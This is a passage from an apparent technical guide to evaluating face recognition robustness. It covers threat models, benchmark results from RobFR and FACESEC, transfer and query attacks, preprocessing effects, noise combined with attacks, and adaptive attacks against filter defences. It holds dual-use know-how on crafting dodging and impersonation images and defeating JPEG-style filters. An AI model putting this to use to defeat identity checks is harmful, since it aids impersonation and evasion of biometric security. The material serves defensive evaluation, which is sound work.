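For the toy crop this gives 0.02/3.20, or about 0.006, so FGSM's budget of 0.010 was more than enough. If we find the smallest successful change for every pair, we can also sort those changes by size to get the success rate at every budget from one run. *Adversarial Frontiers* combines attacks of this kind, on the grounds that a test at one fixed ε can make a failed attack look like real robustness.

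Two details of the usual AutoAttack software can cause errors in an otherwise correct adaptation. It expects pixel values from 0 to 1, so a crop on the −1 to 1 scale would lose everything darker than mid-grey unless the evaluator converts it. Pintor and colleagues also found that AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no successful attack. An average score shift calculated from its output would therefore count those failures as zero, even where the attack had brought the score very close to the threshold.

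The adapted code needs testing before it produces any results. A useful test is to attack a score that is exactly linear in the pixel values, because FGSM then finds the best possible change within the budget, apart from clipping at the ends of the pixel range. The code has a bug if Auto-PGD does not reach the same score as FGSM, if Square beats that score, or if the estimate of ε* is not exact.

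## What the attacker knows and where the change enters

Mahmoudifar's attacks used every weight in the network and changed the crop directly. Few real attackers could do both, so an evaluator has to state what kind of attacker a result applies to. This statement, the threat model, consists of four choices:

1. **Goal.** The attacker wants either to avoid a match, which researchers call dodging, or to cause a false one, which they call impersonation.
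2. **Knowledge.** The attacker may have the whole model, a few facts about it, such as its architecture or training data, or nothing.
3. **Permitted change.** The attacker may make a tiny change to every pixel or a large change to a small area, such as a pair of glasses. It also matters whether each photograph can have its own pattern.
4. **Point of entry.** The change may enter at the aligned crop, the full photograph or the scene in front of the camera.

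### White-box, query-based and transfer attacks

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate its gradients, which PGD requires. A black-box attacker has no access to the weights or gradients and can query the target or develop the attack on a different model.

In a query-based attack, the attacker submits images and uses the system's answers to improve the attack. A similarity score reveals more than "match" or "non-match", so the evaluator should state what the system returns and how many queries the attacker may make. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) used about 10,000 queries to an ArcFace model to design a grey pattern for the forehead. They report a high success rate in digital and physical tests, and the pattern also fooled a FaceNet model that they had not used to design it. A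 limit of five attempts per account would block 10,000 queries to the target, but it wouldn't rule out an attack designed on another model.

In a transfer attack, the attacker designs an image on one model, called the surrogate, and uses it against another. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, measures transferability by the success rate on models other than the surrogate. Transfer attacks are the usual black-box test in face recognition benchmarks because they need no queries to the target model during the search.

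### RobFR: fifteen models and two norms

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, tested 15 ordinary models, nine models with defences and two commercial services. For the open models, they detected, aligned and cropped the faces before applying the attacks, so those results are for changes made to the cropped images. The main test set was LFW, and they set each model's threshold to the value that gave the highest accuracy on that set.

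The benchmark limits the permitted change in two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any colour value, which is the budget ε used so far. The ℓ2 norm, in the form that Yang and colleagues use, is the root-mean-square change over all d colour values:

$$\bar{\ell}_2(\delta) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\delta_i^2}$$

Under an ℓ2 budget, an attack can change a few pixels a lot if it changes the rest very little.

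The white-box attacks include FGSM, the Basic Iterative Method (a close relative of PGD) and the Momentum Iterative Method (MIM), which keeps part of its direction from earlier steps. Yang and colleagues report the success rate at each budget and the median of the smallest changes that flip a decision. The table gives some of those medians for the Basic Iterative Method, measured in grey levels as the largest change to any colour value.

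| | Clean accuracy | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 99.2% | 1.17 | 1.31 |
| ArcFace | 99.5% | 1.53 | 1.20 |
| MobileFace | 99.5% | 1.44 | 0.94 |
| CosFace-IR | 99.7% | 1.78 | 1.09 |
| Model trained on PGD attacks | 91.3% | 10.34 | 10.23 |

All 15 ordinary models had medians below two grey levels for both goals. Training on PGD attacks raised the median to about ten but greatly reduced clean accuracy. The PGD-trained model's dodging median was 6 to 10 times those of the ordinary models under the ℓ∞ norm, which the training had used, but only 2.6 to 4.1 times under the ℓ2 norm.

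Yang and colleagues conclude that impersonation is harder than dodging, but their own white-box medians show the reverse for all of the 15 models except FaceNet. The likely reason is a low threshold, as in Mahmoudifar's thesis. ArcFace's threshold corresponds to a cosine similarity of only 0.28. The conclusion does fit the results against Microsoft's commercial service, where images designed on four open models succeeded in 76.7% of dodging attempts and 65.0% of impersonation attempts.

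They also conclude that a network's architecture affects its robustness more than its training loss. The medians support this only for dodging. Eight networks with different architectures and the same loss ranged from 1.17 to 1.78 for dodging and from 0.77 to 1.09 for impersonation. Five networks with the same architecture and differently named losses ranged from 1.41 to 1.78 for dodging and from 0.92 to 1.41 for impersonation. Two of those five losses have the same formula, yet the networks trained with them had dodging medians of 1.41 and 1.78, so details of training may matter as much as either factor.

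The success rate in *RobFR* counts every wrong decision after the attack, including those the model already got wrong before it. This hardly matters for a model with 99.5% clean accuracy, but for the PGD-trained model the success rate is already about 9% at a budget of zero.

### FACESEC: the same system at 0% and 100%

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) varied the attacker's knowledge in finer steps in *FACESEC*, a benchmark presented at the computer vision conference CVPR. They tested five systems, mostly on closed-set identification, in which the system assigns each photograph to one of 100 known people. The table shows the attack success rates on one system, VGGFace. PGD could change every pixel by up to 8 grey levels. The stickers existed only as digital images, covered about 20% of the picture and could have any colours.

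| | No knowledge | Training data | Architecture | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, dodging | 40% | 51% | 93% | 94% |
| PGD, impersonation | 11% | 21% | 35% | 100% |
| Stickers, dodging | 5% | 6% | 47% | 98% |
| Stickers, impersonation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

For impersonation with stickers, the success rate is 0% or 100% depending on what the attacker knows. In a closed set, impersonation is harder than dodging because the system must identify the attacker as one particular person, whereas dodging succeeds if it picks any of the other 99 people. This comparison doesn't apply to verification, where the two goals require crossing the same threshold in opposite directions.

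The last column also shows that the dodging attack's search was incomplete. PGD achieved impersonation in 100% of the photographs, and any photograph that the system takes for the chosen victim is also one in which it fails to recognise the real person. Dodging must therefore be possible in 100% of the photographs too, although the attack succeeded in only 94%. An evaluator can run this check whenever both goals share a budget and a set of test photographs.

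In *FACESEC*, Tong and colleagues conclude that knowing the architecture helps an attacker much more than knowing the training data. Dodging attacks with stickers on FaceNet succeeded 92% of the time when the attacker knew the architecture and 1% when the attacker knew the training data. However, each closed-set system started from a published, pre-trained network. If the attacker's surrogate models did too, an attacker who knew the architecture also had the target's starting weights, which is a much bigger advantage than knowing the architecture alone. The paper's appendix gives better evidence in a comparison of verification systems. PGD images transferred between two FaceNet models with different training data 94% of the time, but only about half the time between ArcFace models with the same training data and different architectures.

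The permitted change matters as much as the attacker's knowledge. When one PGD pattern had to work for 20 faces instead of one, its success rate against VGGFace fell from 94% to 15%. The success rate of a pattern for a face mask fell only from 100% to 56%. Tong and colleagues also retrained the systems to resist patterned rectangles on the face. The retrained VGGFace was over 70% accurate against sticker and glasses attacks, but mask patterns still succeeded more than 70% of the time against four of the five retrained systems.

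Each closed-set rate comes from 100 photographs, so a result near 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Tests of accessories also need a control, because a plain mask hides half the face and lowers the score even without an optimised pattern. The evaluator should test the same people in plain masks and attribute only the additional errors to the pattern.

### Why a failed transfer attack is weak evidence

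A successful transfer attack shows that the target is vulnerable. A failed one may show only that the surrogate was a poor stand-in for it. In the appendix to *FACESEC*, the researchers gave the attacker VGGFace's training data but not its architecture, and compared surrogates for a PGD dodging attack:

| Surrogate | Success against VGGFace |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 8% |
| Best single model, with momentum | 16% |
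| Four models together | 43% |
| Four models together, with momentum | 51% |
| The target itself (full knowledge) | 94% |

The target was the same in every row. An evaluator who stopped at the first row would report that the target resisted 92% of attacks, even after trying four surrogates and choosing the best. The last row shows that nearly all of those attempts failed because the attack was weak.

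Transfer results also go out of date when attacks improve. *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) used several of the same types of model as *RobFR*. Its attack had a 100% success rate on the surrogate throughout, and it succeeded more often than two earlier methods on models it had not seen. An unchanged target that resisted the 2020 attacks may therefore fail against a newer one. Evaluators should always run a white-box attack if they have access to the weights. Otherwise, they should describe a transfer result as a lower limit on the system's vulnerability and name the surrogates.

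### From the crop to the full photograph

A crop-space attack, like noise added to the crop, tests only the embedding network and the threshold. An altered full photograph also has to pass through the detector, the alignment and the resizing.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, an October 2025 study by Roland Croft and three colleagues at Swordfish Computing, measured the effect of hiding only the preprocessing from the attacker. The attacker had the system's exact ArcFace model but might prepare images with a different face detector or resizing method. The researchers applied three attacks to each of 3,000 photographs of 300 people, using seven detectors and four resizing methods. The attacks were MIM, LowKey and TIP-IM. People could use the last two to stop face recognition systems from matching their own pictures.

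The table shows how often LowKey images avoided a match, for four of the detectors.

| Detector used by the attack | System uses MTCNN | System uses OpenCV | System uses Dlib | System uses RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 66% | 96% | 99% |
| OpenCV | 94% | 100% | 97% | 92% |
| Dlib | 53% | 23% | 100% | 48% |
| RetinaFace | 100% | 64% | 95% | 100% |

When the detectors matched, all three attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time. The lowest success rate for mismatched detectors was 22%, for LowKey images made with MediaPipe or Centerface and tested with OpenCV. MTCNN, RetinaFace and YOLO were almost interchangeable because they crop faces in similar ways. Images made with Dlib did badly against OpenCV, but images made with OpenCV did well against every detector, including Dlib.

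The success rates also depend on the threshold. LowKey images made with MTCNN had an average similarity of 0.39 to the unaltered photograph when the system used OpenCV, and 66% avoided a match. With Dlib the average similarity was higher, at 0.56, yet 96% avoided a match. Croft and colleagues set a separate threshold for each detector, and Dlib's was presumably higher. They also counted every altered image that failed to match as a success, whether or not the original would have matched. If ArcFace works poorly on Dlib's crops, some of those images would have failed to match even without an attack. Comparing results within a column is therefore safer than comparing across a row, unless the evaluator also knows each system's clean FNMR.

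Changing the resizing method had little effect on most attacks. For LowKey, the average similarity stayed between −0.45 and −0.59 in all 16 combinations. The exception was MIM with nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps some pixels and discards the rest. Images from this attack still had a similarity of 0.87 when the system resized them in the same way, and 0.99 when it used any other method. An attack should be strongest when its resizing matches the system's, so the 0.87 suggests a fault in that run.

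In the main tests, the researchers kept the face region found in the original photograph. A real system would look for the face again in the altered one. When the researchers ran MTCNN on the altered photographs, the new region overlapped the old one by 93% or 94%, and the average similarity for LowKey rose from −0.58 to −0.30. The alterations had moved the detector's box, which weakened the attack even though the attacker knew the detector.

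The study used photographs that were already aligned, so it didn't test alignment. Its thresholds also allowed a false match rate of 5%. At a stricter threshold, more of the weakened attacks would still avoid a match, so a mismatch between detectors would probably protect the system less.

### The same files through two pipelines

Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, included alignment in their tests of methods that alter people's photographs to protect their privacy. These methods are dodging attacks, and most published tests of them shrink the whole photograph, or a rough crop, to the size the network needs. The researchers scored the same altered files this way and again after detecting, aligning and cropping the face. They set the thresholds for each pipeline at a false match rate of 1%.

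| Attack | Whole photograph resized | Face detected, aligned and cropped |
|---|---|---|
| MIM | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| The researchers' own earlier attack | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| TIP-IM | 17.8% | 42.9% |

MIM's success rate fell by more than half, while TIP-IM's more than doubled because its designers had optimised it on aligned crops. Testing with the wrong pipeline can therefore overstate or understate an attack's strength and change which attack looks best.

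Most of MIM's drop in success came from how the pipeline samples the image. The face is about 1.28 times larger in the aligned crop than in the resized whole photograph, so the network receives a different sample of the altered pixels. Moving the sampling positions by only half a pixel of the network's input cut MIM's success against one model from 66.0% to 10.5%. Croft and colleagues found that the resizing method matters little, which is compatible with this result because they changed the formula for combining pixels but kept the same region and scale.

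Both studies found little difference between MTCNN and RetinaFace, although they seem to disagree about detectors. Parlayıcı and colleagues explain their result by alignment, which moves every face to the same position whichever detector found it. But the 2025 study got a similar result without any further alignment. Including OpenCV or Dlib would have tested the explanation harder.

Thresholds taken from another pipeline cause a separate error. Ten of the 13 methods that Parlayıcı and colleagues surveyed use the same four thresholds, which date from 2021 or earlier and are supposed to give a false match rate of 1%. On whole photographs, the actual rate was 2.3% to 5.4%. A threshold that is too low makes dodging look harder and impersonation look easier. Correcting the threshold cut one published method's measured impersonation success from 30.2% to 14.1% on the same images.

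The aligned pipeline also predicted the results of Face++, a commercial service, more accurately than the whole-photograph test did. In one test, MIM succeeded on 72.0% of resized whole photographs and 13.0% of aligned crops, and Face++ failed to match 13.1% of the same images. The aligned pipeline's predictions were usually less close than this, with an average error of 7.2 percentage points across four sets of images, compared with 31.7 for the whole-photograph test.

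The gap between the pipelines was wider on newer models. On three recent networks that no attack had used as a surrogate, MIM's success rate fell from 40.9% to 1.9% with the realistic pipeline. This shows that the attack transfers poorly through such a pipeline, but not that the networks would withstand a white-box attack.

### The camera, injection and presentation

A live system takes its own picture, so an attacker who has altered an image file still has to get it into the system. Replacing the camera's image with a file is an injection attack, which a system resists by checking that the image came from its camera. Showing the camera something physical, such as a printed photograph or patterned glasses, is a presentation attack, which a system resists by detecting the object in front of the lens. Separate standards cover testing for the two kinds of attack.

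A PGD result in crop space gives the chance that an altered image succeeds once it is inside the system, but not the chance that an attacker can put it there. An attacker who impersonates someone by injection may not need the adversarial pattern, because an ordinary photograph of the victim would usually match. The pattern matters more when a person also looks at the image, as when an official checks that a passport photograph resembles the applicant.

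Some systems accept uploaded files, so an attacker can submit an altered photograph without an injection attack. Many enrolment systems work this way, and there the risk lasts longer because one altered reference photograph affects every later comparison with it.

Physical tests are slow, so researchers often simulate them. The stickers, glasses and masks in *FACESEC* were all digital. Tong and colleagues argue that a system that resists the simulated attacks will resist real ones at least as well, since a real object has to satisfy more constraints. This holds only if the simulation includes every effect a real object can have. A real mask bends, casts shadows and may confuse the face detector, and some of these effects could help the attacker.

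### What to test at each point of entry

An evaluator who has the model should begin with a white-box attack in crop space, because it takes little compute and is the hardest test of the embedding network. The evaluator should then attack the full photograph and rerun the whole pipeline on the result, including face detection. Parlayıcı and colleagues count a rejection as a success for the attack, which suits a study of privacy but hides the cause of the failure.

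Suppose an attack flips 900 of 1,000 genuine pairs when the change is applied to the cropped face, but only 400 when it passes through the full pipeline. The pipeline may have removed part of the pattern, but the system isn't necessarily safer, because the attack may have been designed for a different detector. When Croft and colleagues designed LowKey images to work with several detectors at once, success against OpenCV rose from 66% to 90%. The evaluator should therefore repeat the full-photograph test with an attacker who knows the pipeline.

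Reporting the average change in similarity alongside the success rate makes such comparisons easier. When Parlayıcı and colleagues varied MIM's budget from 8 to 32 grey levels, the difference in success rate between their two pipelines varied by a factor of 8.2, because success rates can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. The difference in average similarity varied by a factor of only 1.34.

Only a test with real objects, people and cameras covers presentation attacks, and such tests are usually small. If 20 volunteers each try a patterned object once and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

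## Combining ordinary degradation with attacks

A photograph that an attacker has altered can also be dark, noisy or heavily compressed, so testing attacks alone misses some conditions that occur in use. Evaluators combine ordinary degradation and attacks in two ways. A side-by-side test applies them separately to the same image pairs, using the same threshold. A composed test applies both to the same image, for example by attacking a photograph and then compressing it.

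A side-by-side test shows whether a system that is robust to noise is also robust to attacks, and whether a remedy for one makes the system more vulnerable to the other. A composed test shows whether noise and an attack together do more harm than either alone, or whether one partly undoes the other.

### Attack training and fog

Results in an appendix to *OODFace* show why the side-by-side test is useful. Kang and colleagues took models defended against attacks and tested them on the benchmark's ordinary corruptions. The table compares a network without a defence, the same type of network with a filter in front of it, and a version trained on PGD attacks. It lists accuracy on LFW, averaged over five severity levels.

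| | No defence | Bit-depth filter | JPEG filter | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.53% | 99.53% | 99.53% | 90.85% |
| JPEG compression | 98.96% | 98.93% | 98.94% | 90.54% |
| Gaussian noise | 81.77% | 81.74% | 80.61% | 71.37% |
| Low contrast | 89.92% | 90.92% | 89.13% | 61.64% |
| Fog | 90.43% | 89.89% | 89.72% | 57.67% |
| All 20 corruptions | 91.17% | 91.19% | 90.93% | 78.60% |

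The filters made almost no difference. JPEG compression barely lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy from its level on clean images, but fog and low contrast brought it close to chance. In the *RobFR* benchmark, however, PGD training made a network's decisions much harder for attacks to flip. The PGD-trained network would therefore rank first in a test that used only attacks and last in one that used only fog.

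The two results in that comparison come from separate studies, each of which set its own threshold. A proper side-by-side test would use the same threshold and the same list of image pairs for both, so the evaluator could also see whether the same people fail in both tests.

### Twenty-six conditions or 176

Suppose the evaluator tests noise, JPEG compression and lighting at five levels each, and FGSM and PGD at five budgets each.

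| Conditions | Number |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 1 |
| Three benign changes at five levels | 15 |
| Two attacks at five budgets | 10 |
| **Side-by-side total** | **26** |
| Every attack setting crossed with every benign setting | 150 |
| **Total with all crossings** | **176** |

The 150 combinations cover only one order of operations, and the opposite order would add another 150. In each set of 150, 50 combinations involve noise, and running each of those with five random seeds takes 250 runs.

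The running time depends heavily on whether the degradation comes before or after the attack. With 100 steps and ten restarts, PGD takes about 13 minutes for 400 pairs at the speed assumed earlier. If the degradation comes after the attack, the evaluator needs only five such PGD runs, which take a little over an hour, and can reuse the attacked crops for every benign setting. If the degradation comes first, the evaluator must attack each degraded image separately, which takes 75 PGD runs, or about 17 hours.

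A seventeen-hour run is feasible, but interpreting the results is harder because 150 comparisons at the 5% significance level would produce about 7.5 false alarms. An evaluator who runs every comparison and reports the most striking result will often be reporting a chance effect.

It is better to choose a few combinations of degradation and attack beforehand and write them into the protocol. The choice can follow the processing steps that images go through at the site. A service that accepts uploads and recompresses every file should certainly test compression after the attack. For each type of degradation, one typical level and one severe level are usually enough. FGSM can stay in the tests that apply degradation and attacks separately, since PGD is the stronger attack.

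If the attack budget is so large that the attack alone flips the decisions on 98% of the pairs, added noise can raise that by at most two points, so the crossing will seem to add little harm whatever the noise does. To avoid this, the evaluator can use validation pairs to find one budget that flips about a quarter of the decisions and another that flips about half. Three benign changes at two levels each, combined with two budgets, make 12 crossings and bring the total to 38 conditions. A few more crossings, drawn at random from the other 138, would give some protection against a bad choice of the first 12. Anything the evaluator adds after seeing the results needs a label saying so.

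### Judging whether two changes make each other worse

Suppose noise alone causes the system to reject 10% of genuine pairs, an attack alone causes it to reject 40%, and both together cause it to reject 55%. If the failures were independent, we would expect 46%. Two small drops in score can add up to a rejection when neither would cause one alone, so the combined rate can exceed 46% without any special interaction between noise and attack. The failures are also not independent, because pairs that start close to the threshold tend to fail under both.

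The scores give a better standard of comparison. If the two changes simply add up, the score of each pair should be

$$s_{\text{expected}} = s_{\text{benign}} + s_{\text{attack}} - s_{\text{clean}}.$$

For a genuine pair that scores 0.60 when clean, 0.52 with noise and 0.38 under attack, the expected score is 0.30. If the pair scores 0.25, the combination has lowered the score by an extra 0.05. The evaluator can count how many expected scores fall below the threshold and compare that with the number of pairs that failed. A difference between the two counts is evidence of an interaction, at least where the scores are not near the ends of their range.

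### Why order matters

Suppose a genuine pair scores 0.60 and the threshold is 0.40. Poor light lowers the score to 0.50, and the system still accepts the pair. A weak attack on the well-lit picture lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.45, which the system also accepts. But if the same attack lowers the dim picture's score by 0.15 as well, the score falls to 0.35 and the system rejects the pair. Poor light moves the score closer to the threshold, so a weaker attack can cause a rejection.

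Suppose a stronger attack lowers the score of the well-lit picture to 0.35, and a website then compresses the file. This ordinary degradation protects the user because it blurs part of the attacker's pattern, which raises the score to 0.48, and the system accepts the pair.

Attacking a degraded image tests how much the degradation reduces the safety margin, while degrading an attacked image tests whether the attack still works after transmission. If a report lists only "PGD plus JPEG", readers can't tell which was tested.

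The realistic order of degradation and attack depends on where the attack happens. When someone edits an image file, the lighting and sensor noise are already in the image, and any compression by the website comes after the attack. Patterned glasses are worn in front of the camera, so lighting, noise and compression all affect the pattern afterwards. A faithful test of an edited upload might therefore apply noise, then the attack, then JPEG compression.

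When the degradation comes before the attack, the evaluator has to measure ε from the degraded image, because the attacker starts from that image. The noise pattern must also stay fixed while PGD runs. If the code draws new noise at every step, it instead tests a system that adds random noise to its input.

### Sixteen times larger and less harmful

The mildest Gaussian noise in *OODFace*, severity level 1, has a standard deviation of about 20 grey levels, while the largest attack budget in Mahmoudifar's thesis is about 1.3. These figures are comparable because FGSM changes nearly every colour value by the full budget, so its root-mean-square change is also about 1.3 grey levels. The noise is 16 times larger than the attack at severity level 1 and 76 times larger at level 5. Even at level 1, the noise changes about 95% of colour values by more than the attack budget, ignoring clipping.

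A small adversarial change can do more harm than much larger random noise. In *RobFR*, an adversarial change of about 1.2 grey levels was enough to flip half of FaceNet's decisions on genuine LFW pairs. Kang and colleagues also tested a FaceNet model on LFW, and its accuracy averaged 87.84% under random noise of 20 to 97 grey levels. Random changes to the pixels mostly cancel out in their effect on the model's output, whereas an attacker chooses changes whose effects add up.

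Noise and attacks can't share one strength axis. On a graph marked in grey levels, both of Mahmoudifar's attack curves would fit between 0 and 1.3, and the noise results would start at 20. JPEG compression has no fixed place on such an axis, because the same quality setting changes a detailed picture more than a smooth one. Numbering the strengths of each from 1 to 5 only hides the problem, because there is no basis for treating a level 3 attack as equivalent to level 3 noise.

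Averaging the results into one robustness score is no better because, as with averages over corruptions, the ranking depends on what the test includes. Suppose system A averages 95% accuracy over the 15 benign conditions and 35% over the ten attack conditions, while system B averages 85% and 50%. Over all 25 conditions, both average 71%. If the evaluator leaves out FGSM and the benign and attack averages stay the same, A leads by 80% to 76%. If the evaluator keeps FGSM and adds a third attack at five budgets, again with the same averages, B leads by 67.5% to 65%.

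An operator can weight the results for ordinary degradation by how often each condition occurs, but attacks have no such frequency, since an attacker who finds a perturbation size ε that works will keep using it. The two sets of results therefore belong in separate columns, with ordinary degradation described by its settings and attacks by ε.

### Four filters after the attack

The thesis also tests attacks combined with filtering. Mahmoudifar passed the attacked crops through one of four simple filters before the network computed the embedding, to see whether a filter could defend the network without retraining. Kilany and Mahfouz trace the idea to Guo and colleagues, who found such filters surprisingly effective against three kinds of attack on ImageNet photographs, particularly when the network had been trained on filtered images.

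The filters were:

- JPEG compression at quality 50
- Gaussian blur with a radius of 1 pixel, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood
- a 3 × 3 median filter, which replaces each value with the middle one of the nine values around it
- a reduction to 4 bits per colour, which leaves 16 possible values instead of 256

The test used the same 200 genuine and 200 impostor pairs as the main attack experiment, at the same frozen threshold. The attack altered only one image in each pair, but the filter then altered both. The table gives the accuracy on clean pairs and under the two attacks at ε = 0.010.

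| Filter | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00% | 44.25% | 34.00% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 99.50% | 66.50% | 59.25% |
| Gaussian blur | 99.00% | 64.50% | 55.50% |
| 3 × 3 median | 99.75% | 59.25% | 50.75% |
| 4-bit colour | 99.00% | 58.25% | 51.75% |

JPEG did best under both attacks. Under PGD, it raised the number of correct decisions from 136 to 237 out of 400, but it added two errors on the clean pairs. The median filter and 4-bit colour are too close to rank, since each beat the other by four pairs under one of the attacks. JPEG beat blur by 15 pairs under PGD, but the totals are not enough to tell whether this is more than chance. That depends on how many pairs each filter got right and the other got wrong.

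The first row shows 100% accuracy on clean images by design, because the 400 pairs were all ones the system had already decided correctly. On the full test list, a filter might also correct some decisions that were originally wrong, so the filters could reduce accuracy less than the table suggests, or even improve it. The type of error also matters. The four filters caused 11 errors on clean images in total, and eight of these were false matches, including both of the errors caused by JPEG.

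For PGD after JPEG, the thesis reports an accuracy of 59.25% and an attack success rate of 40.25%, which add up to 99.5%. The remaining 0.5% is the two pairs that the system got wrong because of JPEG alone. Leaving them out is reasonable when measuring the attack, but a user of the filtered system would experience all 163 errors.

### How much of the gain was the filter

Part of JPEG's benefit may come from rounding rather than compression. JPEG software takes whole grey levels as input, so the program had to round the attacked crop first. If the clean crop held whole levels, rounding cut a change of 1.28 levels to one. A budget of one level is close to ε = 0.008, at which PGD flipped 55.5% of the decisions without any filter, against 66% at 0.010. Rounding could therefore explain about 10 of the 26 percentage points by which JPEG lowered PGD's success rate. The other filters would have benefited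 in the same way if the program also converted the crops to 8-bit images for them. A run that rounds the attacked crops and applies no filter would measure the effect of rounding alone.

Rounding may also explain why 4-bit colour did relatively badly. Its 16 values are 17 grey levels apart. If the original colour values are spread evenly between these steps, a change of 1.28 levels leaves most of them rounding to the same step but moves about one in 13 to the next, a full 17 levels away. The average change is still 1.28 levels, so the filter concentrates the attack in fewer places but removes little of it.

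JPEG rounds the amounts of its stripe and check patterns, not the pixel values. On a smooth cheek, most of the fine patterns have amounts close to zero. At quality 50, the smallest rounding step in the standard table is 10, so JPEG stores any amount between −5 and 5 as zero. An attack of one or two grey levels typically changes each amount by only one or two, so rounding removes it completely from the patterns whose amounts were close to zero.

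### Attacks that take the filter into account

Mahmoudifar's attacks did not account for the filters. PGD optimized a crop to fool the network without a filter, and the filter then changed that crop into an image that PGD had not tested. The thesis states this explicitly and treats the results as preliminary.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that such tests overstate protection. They examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine learning conference. Seven worked mainly by depriving the attack of a useful gradient, so a gradient search failed even though damaging images still existed. With attacks designed for each defence, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

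One of the six was the set of filters by Guo and colleagues, which included JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction. The best of those filters kept accuracy above 60% under the original attacks, but accuracy fell to 0% under an attack that took the filter into account.

JPEG's rounding hinders an ordinary gradient attack. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the stored JPEG number unchanged, so the calculated gradient is zero and gives the search no direction. An adaptive attack applies the real filter whenever it computes the score and uses a smooth approximation only to choose a search direction. If the filter has random settings, the attack averages over many draws of those settings. Gaussian blur needs no approximation because it is a weighted average, which already has a usable gradient.

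Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is completely specified, using full knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the defence later changes, the evaluator must redesign the attack.

An attack adapted to a defence can still be too weak to test it properly. One defence resized and padded each image at random. Its developers attacked it using a small set of fixed random patterns, and accuracy stayed at 32.8%. They dismissed a search over more patterns as computationally impossible, but Athalye's team optimised over the whole range of patterns and reduced accuracy to zero. Another defence encoded pixel values as strings of ones and zeros. Its developers designed an attack that reduced accuracy to 50%, while the 2018 attack reduced it to 1% with half the perturbation budget.

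Checking for the usual warning signs of a faulty attack doesn't replace an adaptive test either. Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers then began to treat the absence of all five as proof of real robustness, which it is not. In the thesis, for example, PGD beat FGSM with every filter, as it should, yet neither attack had taken any filter into account.

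It is less certain how far the 2018 result applies to faces. The experiment used an ImageNet classifier and a root-mean-square change of 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 13 grey levels, which is ten times Mahmoudifar's largest budget. A filter that gives no protection at 13 levels might still give some at 1.3. At ε = 0.010, 59.25% is an upper limit on the accuracy with JPEG against an attacker who knows about the filter, because that attacker can always submit an image made without accounting for it. The true figure could be far lower. Repeating the seven-step PGD attack through all four filters would take only 11,200 gradient computations.

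An evaluator testing a filter as a defence should report accuracy on clean images with and without the filter, accuracy under an attack that ignores the filter, and accuracy under an adaptive attack that takes it into account. The gap between the two attack results is the part of the protection that depends on the attacker not knowing about the filter. If the adaptive attack reduces accuracy less than the attack that ignores the filter, it is faulty.

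### What survives transmission

The simpler test, in which the attack doesn't account for compression, is still relevant because not everyone who alters an image plans for how it will be processed. Many people apply privacy tools to their photographs without knowing how a website will compress them, and an attacker may have designed an image for another service. It measures how much of such an attack compression removes by accident. In Mahmoudifar's test, JPEG compression at quality 50 removed about 39% of PGD's successes.

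His design fits that question only roughly. The thesis compressed the aligned crop, whereas a website compresses the whole photograph before face detection. A website also wouldn't usually compress the reference picture in the same step. To measure loss in transmission, the evaluator should attack the photograph, compress only that file and run the entire pipeline on it.

Recent work on faces confirms that compression weakens attacks, but by varying amounts. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* measured how much of three attacks, made without seeing or querying the target system, remained after compression to between 512 and 1,024 bytes. Conventional formats removed much more of the attack at smaller file sizes, and JPEG 2000 removed the most in almost every case. The study's own neural compressors removed about the same amount at either size, and one of them left more of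 the attack intact, on average, than any other method in all six comparisons. This is probably a side effect of keeping identity information in so few bytes, because an attack on recognition changes the same features that a good face compressor tries to preserve.

Designers of privacy tools have adapted to compression. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of protective perturbations, reports that JPEG and face-restoration software erase raw pixel noise, and that several newer methods place their changes in frequency bands that survive. However, making an attack work under more conditions can weaken it. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, a version of the LowKey attack built to work with many face detectors was weaker than the original against the one detector the original had targeted. The average similarity to the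 unaltered photograph rose from −0.58 to −0.17, although every image still avoided a match.

The degradation step can borrow from tests of related tools, though their success rates don't carry over to face matching. *Diffusion-Guided Adversarial Perturbation Injection for Generalizable Defense Against Facial Manipulations* (2026) adds the perturbation, then varies JPEG quality from 10 to 100, two kinds of blur, and image size, and reports the area under each resulting curve. Each curve shows where the perturbation stops working. The area is less helpful because, for JPEG, it gives quality 10 as much weight as quality 90, which is far more common.

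Real files often go through several processing steps. *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (2026) found that JPEG compression at quality 75, or shrinking the image to half its size, generally weakened perturbations meant to stop software from editing or animating a portrait. It also suggests that sequences of such steps may weaken them further. *AEGIS* (2025), which protects three-dimensional face avatars, defines two such sequences. One imitates social media by shrinking the image to 80% of its size, compressing it at quality 75, enlarging it again and sharpening it. The other imitates a messaging app by halving the image's size, compressing it at quality 40 and enlarging it again.

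A fixed sequence like these adds one condition for each attack setting, while testing every combination of its steps would add dozens. If the results change a lot, the sequence can't show which step caused it, so the evaluator should rerun it with one step left out at a time. Every sequence also needs a run on unattacked images, because shrinking a face to half size and compressing it at quality 40 may cause rejections even without an attack.

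## What to record so that a test can be repeated

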